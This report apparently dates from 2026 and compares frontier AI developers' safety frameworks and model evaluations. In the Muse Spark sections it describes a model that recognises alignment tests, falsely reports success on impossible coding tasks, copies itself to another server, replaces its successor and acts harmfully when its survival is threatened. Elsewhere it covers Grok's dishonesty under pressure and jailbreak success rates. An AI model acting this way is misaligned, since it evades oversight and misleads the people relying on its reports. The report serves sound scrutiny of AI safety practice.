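| Level before safeguards | Meaning in 2026 | Response in 2025 | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or release could uniquely enable one despite safeguards | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
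| High | Release could substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Release | Deploy |

Meta made the thresholds easier to cross and the consequences of crossing them milder. In 2025 the main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that it was the essential factor. Now the model only has to be a material factor. But Meta may continue at any level once it has shown that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

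This is one of the weakened pause pledges that the Future of Life Institute criticised. Meta must still pause work on a Critical model until the safeguards are ready. The framework acknowledges that the necessary limits on access to the weights are incompatible with active development, but it requires them only as far as they are "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification that it does not apply at the less dangerous High level.

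Another change brought more models under the rules. The 2025 framework applied to models more capable than the most advanced ones in existence, so a model slightly behind its competitors could fall outside it, and Muse Spark might have. The new version also covers any model that is likely to exceed Meta's earlier ones in a dangerous area, or that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train.

To guard against loss of control, Meta concentrates on testing a model before release and monitoring it in use. It reasons that many routes to disaster require one of these safeguards to fail first. Meta examines a model more closely if, for example, it can reliably complete software tasks that take a professional two hours, or deliberately do badly in a test. Evaluators then check whether the model can do the work of a senior research engineer at Meta, or hide its behaviour from monitors.

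The framework contains more numbers than Google's, but Meta offers many as examples it may revise. The Future of Life Institute praised the added detail on threats and asked Meta to set up audits of whether it follows the framework.

### How Meta tested Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch. It describes the first use of the new framework.

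Biological and chemical weapons caused the most concern. Meta and Faculty, an outside company, wrote 44 tasks based on the steps at which attackers usually fail, such as producing an agent or keeping a plan secret. Meta gave the tasks to a version of the model without alignment training. An answer counted as "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the available marks. The model met that standard on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 operational tasks. It had no internet access or other tools, so these results are a lower limit on its abilities.

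An unnamed open-weight model did about as well, with 8, 9 and 12. Meta rated Muse Spark High, although it could have argued that the model added little danger. The rating meant that Meta could release the model only with safeguards, which included refusals and monitoring of users' behaviour over time. The finished assistant refused 98% of dangerous requests in BioTIER, a biosecurity test, and did well against five standard methods of getting past refusals. On this evidence, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower".

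Those five methods were fixed in advance, which is the test's weak point. In a broader test of harmful requests, an attacking model that adapted its approach over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The assistant has filters that the model was tested without, but a determined attacker would also adapt. Meta plans to add more kinds of attack to its biological and chemical tests and may look into adaptive ones.

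In cybersecurity, Muse Spark did well enough on simple hacking puzzles to require harder tests. Irregular, an outside evaluator, found that it solved 19 of 27 isolated attack tasks but completed none of ten attacks across a whole network. It usually failed when it had to move from one computer to the next. Meta rated both cybersecurity risk and loss-of-control risk "moderate or lower".

The table compares some of the results with the limits or reference points that Meta had set.

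| Test | Meta's limit or reference point | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in BioTIER (finished assistant) | At least 80% | 98.0% |
| Realistic network attacks completed | One, undetected, means High | 0 of 10 |
| Long software tasks solved | About 50% suggests a basis for automating AI research | 42.9% |
| Machine-learning competitions with a medal | 60% suggests the same | 15.8% |
| Honesty under pressure | At least 40% | 89.1% |
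| Harmful actions when its goal or survival is under threat | At most 50% | 47.7% |

The last result is just below Meta's 50% limit, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0% on the same test. Meta published the limit on the day it launched the model. A limit that lets a model act harmfully in almost half of such cases is hard to defend as a safety standard, though the timing does not show that Meta chose it to fit the result. Meta's main defence is that the assistant could not act as an agent at launch, so the test concerned later products.

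For the same reason, the April conclusion doesn't automatically apply to later models. Meta published a separate evaluation report for Muse Spark 1.1, which it built for agentic tasks. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version in which several agents reason together and leaves the risk ratings unchanged.

Open weights need a different safety assessment. The April evaluators assumed that users had no access to the weights, so they did not test what an attacker could do by training the model further. Before an open release, the framework requires Meta to consider such attackers and to train dangerous skills into a test copy to estimate the worst case. Any judgement of whether Muse Spark Open is safe depends on this assessment, because downloaded copies lack the assistant's outer safeguards.

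### A model that recognised its tests

Apollo Research, which also tested OpenAI's Astra, found that Muse Spark recognised alignment tests more often than any model it had examined before. Muse Spark acted deceptively in 8% of cases on average, and when given an impossible coding task, it falsely reported success in 30% of cases. When Apollo gave it a strong incentive to pursue a goal, it often copied itself to another server and replaced its successor. The situations were artificial, and Apollo warned that the model's awareness of being tested made its good behaviour hard to interpret.

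Meta searched Muse Spark's written reasoning for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. It found them in an average of 17.6% of samples on public tests, which the model may have read about during training, and 1.0% on Meta's own unpublished tests. Meta then compared the model's behaviour with and without these signs and found a statistically significant difference in three of 20 tests. In one, Muse Spark correctly declined to answer an unanswerable question 82% of the time when it suspected a test and 57% when it did not. In some of the other 17, the model never showed suspicion, so the comparison could not reveal an effect.

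Meta concluded that this did not affect its decision to release the model, because signs of suspicion were rare in the tests of biological and chemical knowledge, never above 2.1%. That is reassuring, but Muse Spark had already scored high enough on those tests to trigger safeguards. The low rating for loss of control, by contrast, depends on the model having scored badly because it lacked the ability. When Meta asked Muse Spark directly whether a task was a test, it identified 66% of the loss-of-control tasks and 33% of the biological and chemical ones as tests.

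The report acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make its results look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out. Meta's launch-day announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), is worded more confidently and says the evaluations "confirm" that Muse Spark lacks the autonomy to pose such risks.

### Whistleblowing and criticism

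In its July index, the Future of Life Institute gave Meta's written whistleblowing policy a reasonable score, but found that the company weakens it in practice by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company) and stifling dissent in other ways.

The best-known dispute of this kind involves Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook who criticised the company in her 2025 memoir *Careless People*. Meta called the book false and defamatory and took her to arbitration over a clause in her severance agreement. An arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. Her case was not mainly about AI safety, but employees considering speaking publicly about a dangerous model may still take it as a warning.

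Under the framework, staff will be able to report breaches internally, either confidentially or anonymously, with protection against retaliation. Meta was still developing the procedures in April. Every report will go to Wang, as chief AI officer, as well as to the director and the internal governance function, even if it alleges that Wang released a model too early. Anthropic employees can send a complaint to an executive who does not answer to the official in charge of the safety policy.

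## xAI and the Grok models

Unlike Meta, xAI does not name the officials who judge how dangerous its models are. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023, and it has belonged to his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Its Grok models work as chatbots, as coding agents, and as an account on the social network X that answers users in public. In 2025 xAI set two numerical limits for releasing a model, and within about a week it released a model that broke one of them. Its current safety framework, in force since 30 June 2026, has no numerical limits.

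### Grok under SpaceX

SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 (Park, 2026, *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*). In July, xAI was renamed SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, after President Trump began to promote the term "super intelligence", Musk said he would change the name again, to SpaceXSI (Reuters, 2026, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*). The safety framework still uses the company's legal name, xAI.

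SpaceX also bought Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, which changed Grok's purpose. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Grok 4.5, the first release after the purchase, as more a tool for coding and agentic work than a consumer chatbot. The company trained Grok 4.6 partly on anonymised data from Cursor users' work. It offered the model first to programmers and office workers and planned to add it to the consumer apps and X later, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

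| Model | Date | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Training in the use of tools |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | Made for coding agents |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | Stronger filter on users' requests |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 (system card) | Several agents can work together |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | First model developed with Cursor |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Longer tasks without help |
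| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | New base model, harder training tasks |

Grok 4.7 is xAI's current flagship. It costs $2 per million input tokens, a quarter of the price of Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Deutscher reported that it beat Fable 5.1 on tests of legal work and chip design but scored below GPT-6 Astra on chip design. Musk has said Grok 4.8 has 2.5 trillion weights, compared with about 1.5 trillion for Grok 4.5 and 4.6. Grok 4.8 had no official release date in early December (Schock, 2026, *Grok 4.8*). Grok 4.7 is a hosted model, but xAI has published the weights of some older models, including Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok 2 in August 2025.

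The company has sometimes published its safety reports late. xAI released Grok 4 without one (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*) and published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) in August. Park reported that Grok 4.5 also launched without a card, though the company has published a *Grok 4.5 Model Card*. The card for Grok 4.6 is dated the day of the launch. Five days later, SpaceXAI corrected several of the card's results, including those on honesty, self-harm and hacking requests.

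### Who does the safety work

xAI writes that it assigns each risk to a "risk owner", who must reduce the risk and watch for serious incidents. It does not publish who these people are, how many there are or whom they report to. Neither the framework nor the Grok 4.6 card names a head of safety or gives the size of a safety team.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute wrote that there was "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, which had fallen from fourth to seventh place in its index. The finding partly reflects xAI's lack of response to the institute's survey, which included questions about safety teams and was answered by five of the nine companies in the index. xAI has staff who build filters and run the tests in its model cards, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have any say over a release. SpaceX has since promised, under the voluntary White House Accord, to form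 an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, although companies that already had such teams made the same promise.

According to press reports, Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, saying that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he headed an AI safety think tank by then. Kim says he complained repeatedly that xAI did not put safety first, and that he worried Grok would encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction, according to Syzov's (2026) *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting. Kang (2026) reported in *xAI Safety* that a former xAI engineer with a similar complaint testified at a New York City Council hearing in October.

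Kim's claims are allegations in a lawsuit. If they are true, an xAI employee pressed for more safety work in 2025 and the company got rid of him. In its December 2025 framework, xAI promised that employees could report breaches anonymously and without retaliation.

### Two limits and how they disappeared

In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework, *RMF Draft* (2025), and promised an update within three months. The update took six. The August version covered two dangers, malicious use and loss of control, and xAI revised it in December to comply with California's new law. The 2026 version follows the European code of practice and has four risk areas:

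- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the December version, set one limit for each of the two older dangers. For malicious use, a system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, taken from a test that xAI had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. For loss of control, a model had to lie in fewer than half the cases of MASK, a public honesty test.

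Unlike the capability thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, these limits measure how a system behaves rather than what the model can do. A far more dangerous model could therefore pass as long as it refused equally often. The first limit was also fairly loose. If a system has an independent 5% chance of answering each restricted question, a user who asks 20 of them has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). One answer is rarely enough to make a weapon, but a patient attacker would keep asking to get more.

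xAI called the limits its criteria for deployment, but it did not say who would check them or what would happen if a model failed. It also wrote that the benefits of a release could conceivably outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. The Future of Life Institute called the limits "effectively non-binding" because no procedure linked a broken limit to a release decision.

The institute stopped collecting evidence four weeks before the current framework took effect. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), xAI promises to develop or release a model only if the risks are "acceptable", and it requires the assessment before public release. That answers part of the criticism, but xAI removed both numbers, and the decision now rests on an "overall judgment" by people it does not name. METR observed in 2025 that xAI relied more on numbers than most companies, which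 is no longer true.

SpaceXAI writes in the Grok 4.6 card that the model is below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but the framework gives no figure for comparison. Without its safeguards, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on a test of practical virology. Meta rated Muse Spark High after it scored 49.7% on similar problems. The two companies may have set up their tests differently, but SpaceXAI's conclusion that Grok offers "limited actionable uplift" needs more explanation than the card provides.

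In December 2025 xAI relied mainly on training Grok to refuse to help with cyberattacks, because outside tests had placed its models below human professionals in cybersecurity. Six months later it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help, and it listed filters and monitoring among its protections. On a test of reproducing known software flaws, Grok 4.6 scored 79.7%, close to the 83.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High. SpaceXAI gives Grok no such rating. It considers the improvements over Grok 4.5 most useful to defenders, and says that outside evaluators confirmed its results using an unrestricted version of the model.

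The institute also criticised xAI for having no data on whether its models could automate AI research. SpaceXAI did test Grok 4.6 on such work. On one test, writing fast code for AI chips, Grok 4.6 scored 37.2%, up from Grok 4.5's 29.7%. The company presents these results as a reason to buy the model, and AI research is not among the framework's four risk areas.

### A model that broke the honesty limit

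MASK uses a neutral question to establish what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. It counts a lie if the model contradicts its own belief. xAI's limit allowed a model to lie in just under half of such cases.

xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1 the week after it published the August 2025 framework. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%. xAI released the model despite this rate and did not directly acknowledge that it had broken its own rule.

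xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives two reasons for considering the model low-risk. It had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4, and xAI did not expect people to use a coding model as a general assistant. The first reason carries some weight, because a weaker model can do less damage. The second is poor. A coding agent can change files and run programs, and its user depends on honest reports of what it has done. If xAI thought that MASK was the wrong test for such models, it could have written an exception into the framework a week earlier.

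Grok 4.6 scored 1.90% on a revised test that no longer counts false statements as lies when the model is obviously playing a role. The change is sensible because playing a role is not lying, but it means the new score is not directly comparable with 71.9% or with the old limit of 50%.

### The image abuses of early 2026

From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Some of the pictures showed minors. Grok's account posted the results publicly.

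X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had opened an investigation of X. The European Commission opened another on 26 January.

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Grok's app, its website and its account on X. In *Grok and @grok on X* (22 January 2026), it rated the overall risk "Unacceptable" and found poor age checks and failing content moderation. Apple's store listed the app as suitable for ages 13 and up. Common Sense Media also called xAI's response on safety dismissive.

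xAI's framework of 30 December describes Grok's presence on X as a safety measure. Because the replies are public, xAI wrote, it can observe problems and respond rapidly. The abuse was spreading on X at the time, and more than a week passed before the first restriction. xAI runs Grok on its own servers and could have switched off the image tool on the first day, so it had the means to act faster.

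None of the four risk areas in the 2026 framework covers sexual images of real people. The framework is about severe and large-scale harm, and other developers' frameworks leave out such images too, so xAI has to handle them through its ordinary product rules. In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI reports that the model complied with 0.00% of requests in a child-safety test. But Grok 4.6 produces only text, and the company's images come from a separate tool, Grok Imagine. In November 2026 SpaceX laid off about 60 people, most of the team behind that tool, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. The cuts make it less clear who maintains the tool's safeguards, although the people laid off were not a safety team.

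### Truth-seeking as a safety method

xAI's stated mission is to understand the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI". Musk argued in 2023 that an AI with this aim would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. In practice xAI trains Grok to be honest and to obey instructions in the right order of priority, and in 2025 it also described telling the model directly not to deceive users.

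Honesty would help prevent loss of control, since a model that reports truthfully on its own actions is easier to supervise. It would do much less to prevent misuse, because accurate instructions for making a pathogen are more dangerous than false ones. Musk would also have to show that an AI interested in humanity would care about it, since people have harmed many animals that they found interesting.

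The company's own tests modestly support the method. The table is from the Grok 4.6 card, and lower figures are better in every row.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lied under pressure (revised MASK) | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Made unsupported factual claims | 0.98% | 1.7% |
| Dropped a correct answer to agree with the user | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Gave in to standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
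| Gave in to StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Helped with harmful or dual-use hacking requests | 7.8% | 6.9% |

All the rates are low, but Grok 4.6 did slightly worse than its predecessor on the three tests of truthfulness. SpaceXAI makes a stronger case on refusals. It wants to block dangerous requests without obstructing legitimate work, and says it never silently passes a request to a weaker model. On the company's own hacking test, GPT-5.6 Sol helped with 35.7% of the harmful or dual-use requests, about five times Grok 4.6's rate, and Grok 4.6 refused none of the harmless ones.

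An outside company, LatchBio, supports the claim for biology. *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* reports that Grok 4.6 did better than any other model LatchBio had tested at refusing disguised dangerous tasks while completing routine research. LatchBio tested a later version than the one at launch, and it was a significant improvement on the versions tested earlier. SpaceXAI adds that no other system scored above 50% on both halves of the test, which suggests that disguised requests still get past most models easily.

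Public scrutiny, the other part of xAI's method, has a mixed record. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and compared itself to Hitler. Users noticed at once, and xAI deleted posts, explained the failure and apologised, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. Kim says in his lawsuit that he then worked on reassessing the model's political bias. The public found the fault only after Grok had published the messages. In December 2025 xAI acknowledged that reports from outsiders are less useful when people use AI in private. Grok's newer customers mostly use it that way, inside coding tools and office software.

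## Mistral, Amazon and Microsoft

xAI was one of three companies to fail the July 2026 index of the Future of Life Institute, and Mistral, the French developer, came last. The institute did not grade Amazon or Microsoft. Both of those companies have published safety frameworks, and both also run large cloud businesses that rent out other developers' models. They therefore make safety decisions about models they did not train.

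### Mistral Large 4

Mistral's flagship, Large 4, nicknamed "Le Chonk", has a trillion weights. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. A public preview began on 6 October. Mistral planned to publish the weights after about three weeks of testing by developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities. This testing period was its last chance to withhold the weights. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that anyone could download them by 29 October, and that a compressed version runs on four high-end Nvidia chips.

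Mistral kept training the model during the preview, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%. The model people downloaded was therefore more capable than the one testers first received, so any safety test of the early preview is weaker evidence about the final weights. The feedback Stanciuc describes was about the product. Testers wanted to control how long the model thinks, and Mistral added two shorter modes.

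The launch announcement contains one safety result. Mistral reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, averaged over three public tests, and that the preview refused 95%. Among the other open-weight models on Mistral's chart, Moonshot's Kimi K3 refused 94%, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 refused 87%, Google's Gemma 4 31B refused 84% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused 51%.

This is a good score, but it applies to the model as Mistral shipped it, and users can train the refusals out of a downloaded copy. Large 4 scored 79% on CyberGym-E2E, which tests whether a model can find, reproduce and patch real flaws in open-source programs. Mistral presents this as a defensive ability, and some customers already use the model to look for ways into their own applications, but attackers also need to find and reproduce flaws.

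In Mistral's defence, attackers already had similar models. Mistral's own chart shows Large 4 scoring 51% on a broader index of hacking tests, below the Chinese models MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%) and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (57%). Large 4 may therefore add little to the danger from hacking. That argument depends on what other companies have released, and it doesn't cover biological weapons, because hacking scores don't measure that risk.

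In August 2026 Mistral also released a safety tool called Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that businesses can use to check for harmful content and filter what their users do. Someone running Large 4 privately can leave it out.

### Why Mistral came last

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Mistral an F in five of six areas and a D− for information sharing. Its overall score was 0.33 out of 4.3. DeepSeek, next to last with 0.47, received the same letter as Mistral in every area except current harms, where it got a D−. That area includes public safety benchmarks, privacy, incident handling and military use. The grades predate Large 4 and Shieldstral.

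The reviewers criticised Mistral's weak benchmark results and its lack of a full safety framework or a published governance structure. They also wrote that its leaders consistently downplay, and sometimes dismiss, the risks of frontier AI and have set out no strategy for controlling or aligning it. Like xAI, Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Its score partly reflects how little it discloses, because outsiders can't give it credit for any safety staff or tests it doesn't describe.

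Mistral argues for open release because it wants governments and businesses to "own, customize, and control their AI", and it offers Large 4 as a European foundation for doing so. It is worried about dependence on a foreign supplier, which is a real danger. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June 2026 because of an American export order, and a customer with a downloaded model would have kept working. But the institute is asking about harm to third parties, and giving customers more control does nothing to prevent them from causing it.

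European law may push Mistral to disclose more. On a public page, Mistral classifies its previous flagship, Large 3.0, released on 2 December 2025, as a general-purpose AI model, lists its versions and offers documentation to download. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The training figures for Large 4 allow a rough estimate of the computation used. If each of the 4,000 chips did 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, somewhat under half its rated speed, for two months (5.2 million seconds), the total would be about 2 × 10²⁵, twice the limit. The true figure could be lower if the chips were often idle, so this doesn't prove that the heavier duties apply. If they do, the European code of practice, which Mistral signed in 2025, becomes important. The passage that METR quotes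 requires signatories to define measurable tiers of systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A document defining those tiers would supply much of what the institute found missing.

### Amazon's Nova and Ergo

Amazon's hosted models are called Nova. Amazon introduced the current generation, Nova 2, as a family of four models, including one that converses in speech. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Amazon announced its next model on 1 December 2026, a year after the last Nova release, and its AI chief, Peter DeSantis, acknowledged that customers had been asking awkward questions.

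The new model, Ergo, is open-weight and meant for coding and long office tasks. It has 1.1 trillion weights but uses only 55 billion at a time, which makes it cheaper to run. Matt Wood, chief AI and technology officer of Amazon's cloud division AWS, said businesses lacked a capable open-weight model from a trusted American organisation (Fried, 2026, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*). Amazon can also afford to give the weights away, because it earns money when customers run the model on its servers.

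On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65.4% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task, about a tenth as much as Opus 5.5, and took 14.3 minutes, less than a third as long. Dividing by the pass rates to account for failed attempts gives a cost per completed task of about $2.16 for Ergo and roughly $16.50 for Opus 5.5, so Ergo's cost advantage falls from about tenfold to nearly eightfold. Someone also has to identify the failures, which reduces the real saving further.

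Gillin (2026), in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*, reported DeSantis's claim that Ergo was close to the latest closed models and "ahead of the best models from just a few months ago". The claim is more striking for safety than for sales, because developers had put some of the best models of early and mid-2026 behind filters or restricted them to approved users. Amazon's coding test cannot show whether the comparison also holds for hacking, but if it does, abilities that were restricted in the spring are now available to download.

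### Amazon's framework and a model it cannot recall

Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It sets critical capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and the automation of AI research. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, where companies describe their own practices, Amazon says it tests Nova models at their maximum capability and puts safeguards in place before deploying any model that reaches a threshold. METR found conditions for halting deployment in Amazon's framework but none for halting development, so Amazon could go on training a model that had crossed a threshold.

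A team called Amazon Nova Responsible AI carries out the tests. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues tested Nova Premier, then Amazon's most capable model, in all three areas and judged it safe to release. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, Amazon also brought in outside specialists to test chemical, biological and nuclear scenarios, and used their findings to improve the model. A second report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*, came out in January 2026, after that model had gone on general sale.

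The Nova models stay on Amazon's servers, so Amazon can still act after release if the evaluators missed something. It cannot do this for copies of Ergo that people run themselves, so their safety depends almost entirely on the judgement made before publication. The framework, as Amazon summarises it, requires special safeguards only for models that reach a threshold, so an open-weight model just below it could be released on the same terms as a hosted one. Deciding safely whether to release Ergo requires a wide margin below the threshold and a test of what the model can do after someone retrains it to cause harm. Meta's framework requires that kind of test before an open release.

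Ergo's licence gives Amazon some legal control over the model's use. Anyone may run, alter and redistribute the model for free, subject to an acceptable use policy. The Rundown AI reports that a company offering Ergo to others as a service needs a separate agreement with Amazon if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Amazon could use those agreements to require large hosts to use filters and check accounts, but a criminal who runs Ergo on rented hardware has no reason to respect the licence.

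### Microsoft's MAI models and four risk levels

Microsoft built its AI business largely on OpenAI's models and has since developed its own under the name MAI. In August 2025 it released MAI-1-preview, its first large language model trained entirely in-house. By November 2026 it was competing on price, and Fried describes Amazon as joining Microsoft in a bet on capable models that are faster and cheaper than their rivals. In 2025 Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI set company-wide rules, and a separate AI Red Team attacked models and products to find weaknesses.

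The *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from February 2025, covers the same weapons and hacking risks as Amazon's, along with advanced autonomy, which includes AI research. Evaluators place a model at one of four levels in each area. The levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as METR quotes them, are these:

| Level | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Low | Does not answer questions about such attacks, or gives only public information |
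| Medium | Gives an expert some help with a known threat |
| High | Gives an expert meaningful help with a new threat, or someone with moderate skill meaningful help with a known one |
| Critical | Gives an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for someone with little skill |

The scale accounts for who is asking, which matters because an answer that is useless to an expert can be decisive for a student. However, the definition of its lowest level, "low", is flawed because it also fits a model that knows a great deal but refuses to answer. Microsoft's commitment to draw out a model's full abilities should prevent evaluators from rating such a model "low" if they test a version that doesn't refuse.

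The line between the upper levels is also open to argument. Help with a new threat is "high" and help with a "highly dangerous" new threat is "critical", but nearly all new weapons of this type would be highly dangerous. Microsoft's framework is stricter than Amazon's in one respect, because it sets conditions for halting development as well as deployment.

### When one company builds a model and another sells it

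Amazon will keep selling other developers' models, including Anthropic's, through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models. Gillin reports that Bedrock offers more than 100 open-weight models. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service Azure.

The maker is in the best position to test for dangerous abilities because it has the intermediate versions and the copies that don't refuse requests, and it can retrain the model if a test goes badly. The distributor runs the servers, so it guards the weights there, knows the customers and can cut off an abuser. Each needs the other's help, since a maker may not see an attack that is spread across a distributor's accounts, and a distributor that receives a finished model has little time to examine it. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* says customers regularly ask for the latest models as quickly as possible after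 release.

In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve either company's release of a model above a certain level of ability, such as GPT-4. This gave Microsoft a say before OpenAI launched a model, and let OpenAI object to what Microsoft did with it. Such a board works for two close partners, but it would be hard to copy for a catalogue of 100 models from many developers, some of whom have no contract with the distributor because anyone may download their weights.

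Amazon's framework does not fill that gap. The passage METR quotes requires the development team to add safeguards when "an Amazon frontier model" crosses a threshold. As worded, this leaves out models that Amazon only sells. That is reasonable for a hosted Claude model, because Anthropic has its own framework and tests. But if the maker of an open-weight model publishes no framework, the distributor may be the only company able to check what customers do with it, and those customers can still download the same weights and run them elsewhere.

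### What they publish about a model

METR's comparison of December 2025 shows how Amazon's and Microsoft's written policies differ.

| | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scale | One critical threshold per danger | Four levels per danger |
| Commitment to full elicitation | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting development | No | Yes |

A company's safety policy sets out what it intends to test, but readers need a report on the individual model to learn the results. Amazon has the clearest record of the three companies. Its evaluations of Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite apply its framework to each model, so readers can compare the conclusions with thresholds Amazon had already published. An equivalent report on a new MAI flagship would give the model's level in each of Microsoft's three areas and describe the tests behind each rating.

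Mistral's announcement of Large 4 gives many capability scores and a refusal rate. These help customers choose a model, but they don't show how much a retrained copy could help someone build a weapon. Amazon has published a model card for Ergo alongside the weights on Hugging Face. An evaluation like Nova Premier's would be more useful for Ergo than it was for Nova if the evaluators also tested retrained copies.

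## DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot in China

Chinese companies have published many of the strongest open-weight models, but by early December 2026 two of the four leading developers were offering their newest flagship only as a hosted model. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max without its weights, and Z.ai gave GLM-5.4 to paying subscribers first. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published the weights of their current flagships. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with safety frameworks, and none of the four was among them. Chinese law requires all four to test and register a chatbot before the public can use it.

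### The current flagships

| Developer | Flagship | Released (2026) | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September, updated 17 October | Public |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | Public since early November |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 16 November | Not public |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.4 | 23 November | Publication planned |

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model has 552 billion weights. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, reports that DeepSeek published it under the MIT License, which allows commercial use with very few conditions. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026) reports that the October update improved the model's reasoning, coding, agentic work and image understanding.

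Kimi K3.1 Pro is about five times larger, with 2.8 trillion weights, and has Moonshot's own licence (Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). Moonshot immediately offered the model through its apps and API and promised to release the weights by 4 November. They were on Hugging Face by the next day (TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026)).

Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion weights and uses 71 billion of them at a time. It came first on four of the 16 tests for which Alibaba published results, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 took first place on the other 12.

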